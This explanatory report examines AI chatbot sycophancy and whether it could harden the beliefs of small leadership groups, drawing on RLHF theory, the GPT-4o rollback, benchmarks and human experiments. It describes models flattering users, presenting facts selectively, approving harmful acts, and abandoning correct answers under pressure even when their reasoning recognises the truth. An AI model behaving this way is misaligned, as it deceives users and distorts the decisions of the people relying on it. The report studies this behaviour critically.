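# Sycophantic AI Advisers and the Beliefs of Small Leadership Groups

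## Why AI advisers agree, and what would have to be true for leaders to be affected

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to match or praise a user's stated view or plan regardless of its merits. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have shown this tendency on medical, political and mathematical questions. Chief executives, government ministers and military commanders also use these chatbots, which raises two questions. Do leaders who consult an agreeable model come to hold more extreme or more confident views? And does a small leadership group, a handful of people who decide together for a company, a government or an armed force, then correct mistakes in its shared beliefs or compound them?

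Suppose that five executives already favour a merger with a rival firm. The evening before they decide, each asks a chatbot some version of "I think we should do this, the savings look strong, what do you think?" Each reply calls the plan sound, describes the savings at length and mentions the risks near the end. When the executives compare notes in the morning, they seem to have five independent opinions in favour, even though each reply started from the opinion of the person asking. They have lost nothing if the merger is a good one, but if it is a bad one, they have missed a chance to notice.

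### What counts as sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes confirming a mistaken calculation and accepting a flawed premise, and it counts beliefs that a user only implies by how they frame a question. A chatbot is sycophantic in this narrow sense if an executive writes that a rival's sales doubled last year, when they rose by a tenth, and the chatbot bases its analysis on the doubling.

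Axios' *AI sycophancy* also reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that assistants sometimes changed accurate answers when a user questioned them, and tended to admit mistakes they had not made. Praise is a looser case, since "a bold and well-judged strategy" makes no claim that anyone could check. Selective use of facts is harder still to spot, because a reply can give five true arguments for the merger and none against it without containing a false sentence. This selection may have the most effect on people's beliefs. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which the one-sided supply of facts, more than the feeling of validation, made people's political attitudes more extreme.

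An AI adviser's agreement does not by itself prove sycophancy, because the user may be right. SycEval, a 2025 test of older models, therefore separates "regressive" sycophancy, in which the model gives way to a user who is wrong, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it gives way to one who is right. It found that rebuttals with citations were the most likely to move a model to a wrong answer, so leaders who support a mistaken view with a consultant's slides may be more likely to win the model's agreement. For a question with no answer key, such as whether to merge, a better check is to have an opponent of the plan ask the same model. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a similar test with moral disputes, in which models validated whichever side's account they received.

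### How training on human ratings produces agreement

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then tunes it on examples of good replies. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

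If raters tend to prefer replies that share the user's belief, the reward model scores agreement higher, because it learns from their choices and has no separate source of truth. The final training step then makes agreement more common. Sharma and colleagues studied a set of Anthropic's preference data and found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. They also found that optimising for the resulting scores sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

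Shapira and colleagues worked out the arithmetic of the last two steps. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning picks into scores, the chance that raters pick reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training then reweights the model's replies:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

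Here β stands for how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. In an invented example, every agreeing reply has one score and every correcting reply another. If raters pick the agreeing reply in 73 pairs out of 100, its score is 1 point higher. A model that endorsed a false belief 30 per cent of the time before this step will endorse it 54 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 2. If raters instead pick the correcting reply in 73 pairs out of 100, the figure falls from 30 to 14 per cent at β = 1.

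The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief to begin with. A model that endorsed it only 1 per cent of the time would rise to just under 3 per cent at β = 1, because its replies contain little agreement to amplify. Models are therefore fairly unlikely to start endorsing beliefs that contradict settled facts. Their replies about whether a particular merger is wise presumably vary a good deal, so the raters' lean can have a larger effect there.

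Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. The researchers then drew several replies from a language model and kept only the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for further training. As the number of draws grew, the share of sycophantic replies rose on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and fell on the others. The large companies keep their own reward models private, and those may favour agreement more or less than the public ones do.

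The reason a rater would favour a reply that endorses an error is less certain. The reply may feel more supportive, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and so think the reply is correct. From the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but chatbot users are in almost exactly that position when they press the thumbs-up button.

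### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such a signal in training, which led to the best-known case of sycophancy so far. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon reported extravagant compliments, and on Reddit they compared replies that praised people for stopping their medication, one of which said "I am so proud of you." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the model "glazes too much", using a slang term for flattery. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

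In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that in some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a measurement of how much each change contributed.

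According to OpenAI, the new model did well in scripted evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because users liked it. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision. Anyone who judges a chatbot by how satisfying its advice is has the same problem. An executive who finds the advice excellent has learned little about whether it was frank.

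### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

Developers have since trained against the problem. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had replies scored for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. This resembles the remedy that Shapira and colleagues derive, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores from OpenAI's internal test, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials on live traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models that summer and was still somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3.

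Anthropic's own figures for 2026 are low. Its automated audit rates models from 1 to 10 for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports from the company's documentation that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77 across about 4,000 investigations per model. The averages come without confidence bounds, and Anthropic is grading its own models.

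Outside testers have found much more sycophancy, partly because they look for it under harder conditions. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, reports that a study in *Science* in March 2026 found that eleven leading systems affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long a model keeps a correct answer when a user persistently disputes it. The user was also a language model, instructed to hold a mistaken belief, never concede it, and bring a new one-sentence argument on every turn. It continued until turn 25 or until the model under test "collapsed", meaning that it asserted the false belief as its own unconditional view. Half of the 200 starting questions rested on a false fact and half on a stereotype.

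| Model | False fact, collapsed by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include a few questions, between 2 and 8 per cent depending on the model, for which the model did not have the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, including its own. A human labelled 100 turns without seeing its verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts in 88 per cent of cases.

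In one run, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held to that for several turns, but gave way at turn 12. In the reasoning it wrote before that reply, it identified agreement as a lie. Across the models whose reasoning can be inspected, Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, so ignorance does not explain most of them.

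Few executives will argue with a chatbot through 24 rebuttals, so the turn 5 figures are a better guide to ordinary use, and they are still high for false facts. Anthropic's low scores are consistent with this because Anthropic counted praise and agreement that users hadn't pressed for, while Tang and colleagues pressed the models. The user's manner also matters when there is less pressure. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that "the more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is", and a working paper from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found that models were less sycophantic when the chatbot first turned the user's statement into a question. An executive who types "I think we should merge" is therefore likely to get a more agreeable answer than one who types "should we merge?", and people who have already made up their minds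 tend to write the first.

### Extremity, confidence and accuracy

Taking such advice can change a person's extremity, confidence and accuracy, and these can move in opposite directions. Extremity is how far a view is from the neutral point, or how far a choice is from the middle of its range. Confidence is how sure the person is of the view. Accuracy is how close the view is to the truth, where there is a truth to compare it with.

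Suppose the chair of a merging company expects the deal to raise the combined firm's value by 20 per cent within a year, and is 60 per cent sure she is right to within five points. After an hour with a chatbot, she expects a rise of 12 per cent and is 90 per cent sure, with the same margin. The actual rise is 4 per cent. Her estimate has become less extreme, since 12 is closer than 20 to the neutral point of no change, and more accurate, since her error has fallen from 16 points to 8. But her confidence has risen by half, even though the true figure lies outside her new range of 7 to 17 per cent.

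Someone who measured only extremity would conclude that the chatbot had made her more sensible. But her increased confidence may harm her decision more than the moderation helps it, because a person who is 90 per cent sure has little reason to order another valuation. If the finance director moves from expecting a gain of 2 per cent to expecting 5 per cent, by contrast, his view becomes both more extreme and more accurate. A result about extremity, confidence or accuracy should therefore not be treated as a result about either of the others.

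### Four links from chatbot to decision

For sycophancy to distort what a leadership group decides, four things have to be true together.

1. Leaders consult the model, and do so on the decisions that matter, rather than only to draft speeches or shorten documents. The evidence here concerns chief executives, and military and government users.
2. The model agrees with them. The measurements above bear on this in general. The chatbot Grok, which praised its owner Elon Musk, bears on it for one unusually powerful person.
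3. Their views harden, in extremity or in confidence. This link has the most evidence: a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user goes astray, experiments in which agreeable chatbots hardened people's opinions, a test of managers who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price, and the public episode of the investor Geoff Lewis. An experiment in which AI advice moderated people's choices points the other way.
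4. The group fails to correct them. Most of the research stops short of this point, because it follows individuals.

No study appears to have followed a real leadership group through all four. The decision is protected if any one of them fails, for example because a finance director never uses chatbots, a model lists the objections first, or a colleague asks an awkward question at the meeting.

Two ideas from social psychology suggest why nobody may ask the awkward question. Group polarization is the finding that like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Five executives who average 7 out of 10 in favour of the merger before they meet may average 8 afterwards. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the way members of a cohesive group suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. One member keeps a reservation to himself,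 and the others take his silence for support. Groupthink in this sense requires someone with doubts, and there may be no such person if the chatbot talked all five executives out of theirs the night before.

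## A formal model in which even a perfectly rational user is misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agreeable chatbot can mislead a careful reasoner. Its simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. She never tires, misremembers or enjoys flattery, but in many of the simulated conversations she still becomes almost certain of something false.

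### One round of the simulated conversation

The user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question. The researchers use the example of whether vaccines are safe, where the true answer is yes. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She draws it at random from her current belief, so if she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion in about 70 per cent of rounds.
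2. The bot collects two facts that bear on the question, such as a study of vaccines and autism and a report of one child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply contains whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
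4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from the new belief.

Each reply is sycophantic with probability π and impartial otherwise. A sycophantic reply only backs whatever the user said last, so the program doesn't steer her towards a particular answer.

The user starts with 50 per cent confidence in the false answer, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues call it a delusional spiral when her confidence grows over the conversation, and a catastrophic one when it reaches 99 per cent at any point. They chose 99 per cent as a level at which a person might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

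### Two kinds of bot and two kinds of user

The researchers repeated the simulation with two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. One bot may invent facts, while the other reports only true facts but chooses which one to mention, much as a chatbot might cite real sources selectively. The naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. The warned user knows that replies may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates that frequency, π, together with the answer as the conversation goes on.

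The table shows how often catastrophic spirals occurred. The baseline is the rate with a bot that is always impartial. That rate is very low but above zero, because a run of misleading facts can occur by chance.

| | Naive user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Above the baseline from π = 0.1; reaches 50% at π = 1 | Above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5; declines from π = 0.6 |
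| Bot reports only true facts | Lower, but still above the baseline from π = 0.1 | Above the baseline from π = 0.2; higher than with the inventing bot |

The figure is 50 per cent because, at π = 1, the inventing bot's replies contain no information about the truth. Half of the naive users therefore become certain of the right answer and half of the wrong one, depending on the opinion they happened to voice first. Chandra and colleagues also ran a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of inventing facts.

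Warning the user helped a great deal. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the paper plots the warned user's rates on a scale that ends at 1.5 per cent, while the naive user's scale runs to 60 per cent. Probability theory explains why the warned user's rates are so low. If a Bayesian user starts at 50 per cent and has a correct picture of how the bot might behave, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the values of π that she considers possible. The warned user meets that condition, but the naive user does not, because she is certain that the bot is impartial and never reconsiders. Although she reasons perfectly, she starts from this false premise about her adviser, which is the source of most of the danger in the model.

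### A worked example with one executive

Suppose one of the five executives discusses the merger with a chatbot, and the merger is a bad plan. The calculation below uses the paper's probabilities but does not appear in the paper. Each fact supports the plan with probability 0.4 if the plan is bad and 0.6 if it is good.

An honest chatbot reports one fact at random, so it reports a supporting fact 40 per cent of the time. A selective chatbot never states anything false, but it looks at two facts and reports a supporting one if it can. Both facts count against the plan 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the selective chatbot reports a supporting fact the other 64 per cent of the time.

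The executive begins at 50 per cent, which means odds of 1 to 1 that the plan is good. She is naive, and she tells the chatbot in every round that she favours the plan. A supporting fact multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and an opposing fact divides them by 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, each report moves her up or down by ln 1.5, or 0.4055. Her average movement per round is:

honest chatbot: (0.40 − 0.60) × 0.4055 = −0.081

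selective chatbot: (0.64 − 0.36) × 0.4055 = +0.114

Confidence of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1, which is 4.6 on this scale. The selective chatbot therefore takes her from 50 to 99 per cent sure that a bad plan is good in about 40 rounds. With the honest chatbot, she would instead become 99 per cent sure that the plan was bad after about 57 rounds.

Now suppose she knows that the chatbot always selects. She can work out that it would report support 84 per cent of the time for a good plan and 64 per cent of the time for a bad one. A supporting report then multiplies her odds by only 0.84 / 0.64 = 1.31. An opposing report multiplies them by 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44, because the chatbot gives one only when it has found nothing favourable. Her average movement per round becomes:

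0.64 × ln(0.84 / 0.64) + 0.36 × ln(0.16 / 0.36) = −0.118

She returns to the truth faster than she would with the honest chatbot, because an objection from an adviser who always looks for support for her view is strong evidence, and she weighs it correctly.

### Why true facts can fool a warned user more than inventions

The warned user in the simulations knows less than this executive, because she has to work out how often the bot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is harder for her when the bot reports selected facts than when it invents them, and the merger example supports their suspicion.

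A chatbot that always invents support backs the plan in every round. An honest chatbot would back a good plan ten times in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a warned executive soon becomes suspicious. The selective chatbot backs the bad plan 64 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent she would expect from an honest chatbot discussing a good plan. She would typically need more than a thousand rounds to tell the two explanations apart at odds of 99 to 1. If the chatbot were selective in five out of six replies and reported at random in the others, the rates would be identical, and she could never tell the explanations apart by counting.

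She can learn more by changing what she tells the chatbot. If she argues against the merger, the share of the selective chatbot's reports that favour it falls from 64 to 16 per cent, while the honest chatbot's share stays at 40. The simulated user runs this test by accident, because she draws a new opinion in every round. A naive user is also safer if she voices her doubts. If the chatbot always selects and she states each opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, she moves towards the truth, on average, as long as she is less than 71 per cent sure of the bad plan. Above 71 per cent, she moves towards certainty in it. An executive who comes to the chatbot nearly convinced is therefore in more danger than one who is undecided, even when both receive advice of the same quality.

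### How real people respond to warnings

Unlike the warned user in the model, real people may not take full account of what they have learned. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label during the eight-turn conversation. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or, in addition to that warning, that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

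The two banners about agreement lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. Neither banner reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but a small benefit is still possible. The banners reduced belief in being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals extended to reductions of about 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

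Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result for political discussions, where warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident. Chandra and colleagues mention that the heavy ChatGPT users Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks came to suspect flattery but kept spiralling. Telling an executive that her chatbot tends to agree with her may therefore make her think less of the chatbot without making her any less sure of the merger.

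### An experiment in finding a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion using a different mathematical approach and then tested it on people. Their user is also Bayesian, but she chooses among many hypotheses instead of two. She sees some initial data and tells the chatbot which hypothesis she currently favours. An honest chatbot would ignore her choice and draw its next example from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were true. She then updates on this example as if it were independent evidence.

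Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before, so the group as a whole learns nothing. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her own hypothesis and becomes more confident in it. Similarly, with the inventing bot at π = 1, some users become certain of one answer and others of the opposite, while their average belief remains at 50 per cent.

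The experiment had 557 participants, recruited online, and used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that increase by two". A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed participants two more sequences, one at a time, and they gave a new guess and rating after each.

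All the chatbots were supposed to run the same game, but the researchers gave them different instructions for choosing sequences. A confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 to a participant who had guessed "increases by two", while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. Another chatbot showed random even numbers, and one received no special instructions about sequences.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
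|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths instructed a fifth chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically, without telling it how to choose sequences. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, more than with the default chatbot, though the paper does not report a test of that difference. If the difference is real, the choice of examples mattered more than the praise.

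The most useful comparison is between the default chatbot and the random sequences. People who saw random sequences found the rule about five times as often. Most of them still failed to find it, but their average confidence fell sharply, which is a reasonable response to evidence against their guesses. With the default chatbot, 94 per cent failed to find the rule and average confidence rose slightly. In a business setting, the random-sequence group would probably order more research and the chatbot group would go ahead.

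The evidence for other comparisons is weaker. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences was not statistically significant, and the difference between the default chatbot and disconfirming sequences was significant only in a one-sided test. The researchers had not planned the comparison with random sequences before collecting the data, although the gap of 23.6 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. Dropout may have slightly distorted this gap, since 16.1 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the confirming group.

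The task also had low stakes. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and had no reason to care which rule was correct. Batista and Griffiths note that the default chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would be a sensible way to follow instructions. The effect on the participant would be the same.

### How far the assumptions hold for leaders

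Chandra and colleagues model a question with two possible answers. A merger decision involves many more possibilities, including different prices, different timing and buying a different firm instead. With only two answers, a user who becomes more confident also moves further from the midpoint, so the model cannot separate confidence from extremity. Batista and Griffiths's analysis allows for many hypotheses and still predicts rising confidence, which suggests the result does not depend on having only two answers.

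The simulated user also gets no evidence from anywhere except the bot, whereas executives read accounts, hire consultants and watch markets. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a continuous version of the model that includes outside evidence. They write H for the user's belief on the logarithmic scale, with 0 meaning undecided. In the simplest case, where she has no prior leaning and no outside evidence, her belief changes at the rate

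dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here a is the strength of the feedback, defined as the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her fondness for flattery, and r is the rate at which she would switch between the two views if left alone. When H is small, sinh H is almost equal to H, so the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r)H. If a is less than 2r, any slight leaning fades. If a is greater than 2r, the leaning grows until she settles into a confident belief on one side or the other.

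In this model, genuine outside evidence can bring the user back from a false belief if it is strong enough. Ghosh and colleagues find that a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts is harder to counter than one that gets facts wrong, because its selections push in the direction she already leans. The work is theoretical and has no data from people. In the merger example, the selective chatbot moves the executive +0.114 per round, and one honest fact of the same strength moves her −0.081 on average. As a rough estimate, she would need about three honest facts from elsewhere for every two that the chatbot selects, if she gives both sources equal weight.

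The size of the effect depends heavily on the parameter values, which Chandra and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily but to be plausible. They say that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern. For π they cite a range of 50 to 70 per cent from SycEval, which includes cases where the user was right. According to Batista and Griffiths, the models in that test behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent. Newer models can do much better on medical questions, where *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophancy rates of about 2 to 3 per cent in single exchanges and 6 to 9 per cent in conversations of several turns.

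In the merger example, if the executive always favours the bad plan, a chatbot that selects true facts will push her towards it on average only if it is sycophantic in more than 42 per cent of its replies. For a chatbot that invents support, the threshold is 17 per cent. Below these rates the honest replies outweigh the sycophantic ones, though a run of misleading facts can still deceive some users. The medical figures fall well below both thresholds, but they come from questions with known answers, and the rates for questions of strategy are probably higher.

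The rate of sycophancy may also change during a conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a follow-up by Ghosh and colleagues, describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction. Spirals develop faster in this model than in one with a fixed rate.

The follow-up addresses another omission, the lack of colleagues. Ghosh et al. simulate networks of 1,000 people who each talk to a chatbot and to their neighbours. Without outside help, the false belief persists. If a small share of the best-connected people learn the truth and keep repeating it, the average belief eventually tips back. The simulation assumes these "teachers" ignore social pressure, so it cannot show whether real experts would resist it. In a company, the best-connected person is often the chief executive, and the remedy works only if she knows the truth.

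Human advisers can also make the problem worse. Chandra and colleagues note that people have always flattered their superiors. They cite Canice Prendergast's economic theory of "yes men" and the common view that the very rich and powerful lose touch with reality because nobody contradicts them. In the worked example, a deputy who reads two reports and passes on the favourable one will, like the chatbot, supply support for a bad plan 64 per cent of the time. If the executive hears one such fact a day from her deputy and another from her chatbot, and trusts them both, she will be 99 per cent sure of the plan after about 20 days instead of 40.

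## Experiments in which agreeable chatbots hardened people's views

The models in the previous section assume a rule for how users change their minds. Two research teams instead compared real people who talked to an agreeable chatbot with people who talked to a critical one. One team studied conversations about politics and the other studied conversations about personal quarrels. In both studies, the people who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up more sure of themselves and liked the chatbot more.

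### Political opinions after one conversation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their designs. The experiment on gun control had 1,083 American participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short discussion with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again.

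The researchers told one group's chatbot to validate the participant's view, and another's to question that view and open the participant to other perspectives. A third group talked to the standard model with no special instructions. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats, so any change in its answers had to come from something other than a political discussion, such as answering the same question twice.

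The researchers repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. They then tested which part of sycophancy caused the effects, using another 1,183 people and GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They left out the standard model and divided the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed.

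In the main results Iyer quotes, the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. These are small changes. Someone who rated her support for gun control at 80 out of 100 would move to about 83. But the changes followed a single short conversation on a subject that most Americans have heard argued for years.

Users of the agreeable chatbot also rated themselves as more intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful, according to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*. Most people already think they are better than average on such traits. The disagreeable chatbot lowered these self-ratings. An executive who feels unusually well informed after using a chatbot has less reason to consult anyone else.

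In the comparison of chatbots with and without facts, the agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one only when both supplied facts. This fits the selective-facts mechanism in Chandra and colleagues' model. People's enjoyment, however, depended on validation. A developer could therefore remove the compliments from a chatbot and make it less pleasant without making it less likely to harden opinions.

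The work is still a preprint. Hedrih noted in January 2026 that it had not been peer reviewed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a later paper on how users rate sycophantic answers, cites its first version.

### Whether standard and disagreeable chatbots changed opinions

Rathje and colleagues expected the standard model to make attitudes more extreme as well, but Iyer reports that the effect was not statistically significant. This weakens the claim that ordinary chatbots harden opinions, because few people instruct a chatbot to agree with them. However, the result does not rule out a small effect, and it covers only GPT-4o and the extremity of attitudes. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, the newer GPT-5.1 slightly raised people's confidence by default.

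Published accounts conflict over the effect of the disagreeable chatbot. Futurism reported that it lowered neither extremity nor certainty compared with the control group. But Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that disagreeable chatbots decreased both, and Iyer quotes a fall in extremity of 2.28 points against the control condition. The researchers' statement and a quoted figure deserve more weight than a news summary, so disagreement probably did moderate people's positions in at least one experiment. The evidence on certainty is weaker because the researchers do not specify in the abstract whether certainty fell relative to the control group or to where participants began. Results may also have varied between the experiments.

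If the 2.28 figure is right, an argumentative chatbot moderated people about as much as an agreeable one hardened them, so "argue against this plan" would be a useful instruction for an executive to give. It may help least on the issues where she is most committed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a particular political stance. Participants with moderate views seemed easiest to persuade, while those with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers drew this from reading the conversations and call it exploratory.

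### How often models approve of what people do

Political questions have no agreed right answer, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used situations in which most onlookers had already reached a verdict. It found that eleven leading systems affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

The researchers gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit readers had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. Another language model labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. The approval rate is the share of approving replies among those that took a side.

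HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) compares replies to a Reddit poster who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree at the entrance to a park with no bins. The readers' favourite answer was that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models sided with the poster on 51 per cent of the Reddit posts, where the readers' rate was zero by design. On the general requests, people approved 39 per cent of the time and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. The headline figure of 49 per cent appears to average these two gaps, so it is probably a difference in percentage points, since a proportional increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models approved about 87 per cent of the actions in the general requests, more than twice the human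 rate.

Among replies that took a side, the models approved of the harmful acts 47 per cent of the time. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it approved of roughly one harmful act in ten. It took a side on 885 of the 3,027 general requests. The preprint version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that the findings also held when the researchers counted implicit approval. That preprint dates from October 2025, so the tests predate the models of 2026.

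### Effects on people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues next ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the readers. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

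In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The researchers checked that the agreeable version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, which makes the comparison more realistic than one with a chatbot built to flatter without limit.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, in points on seven-point scales. All of the differences are statistically significant.

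| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
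| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

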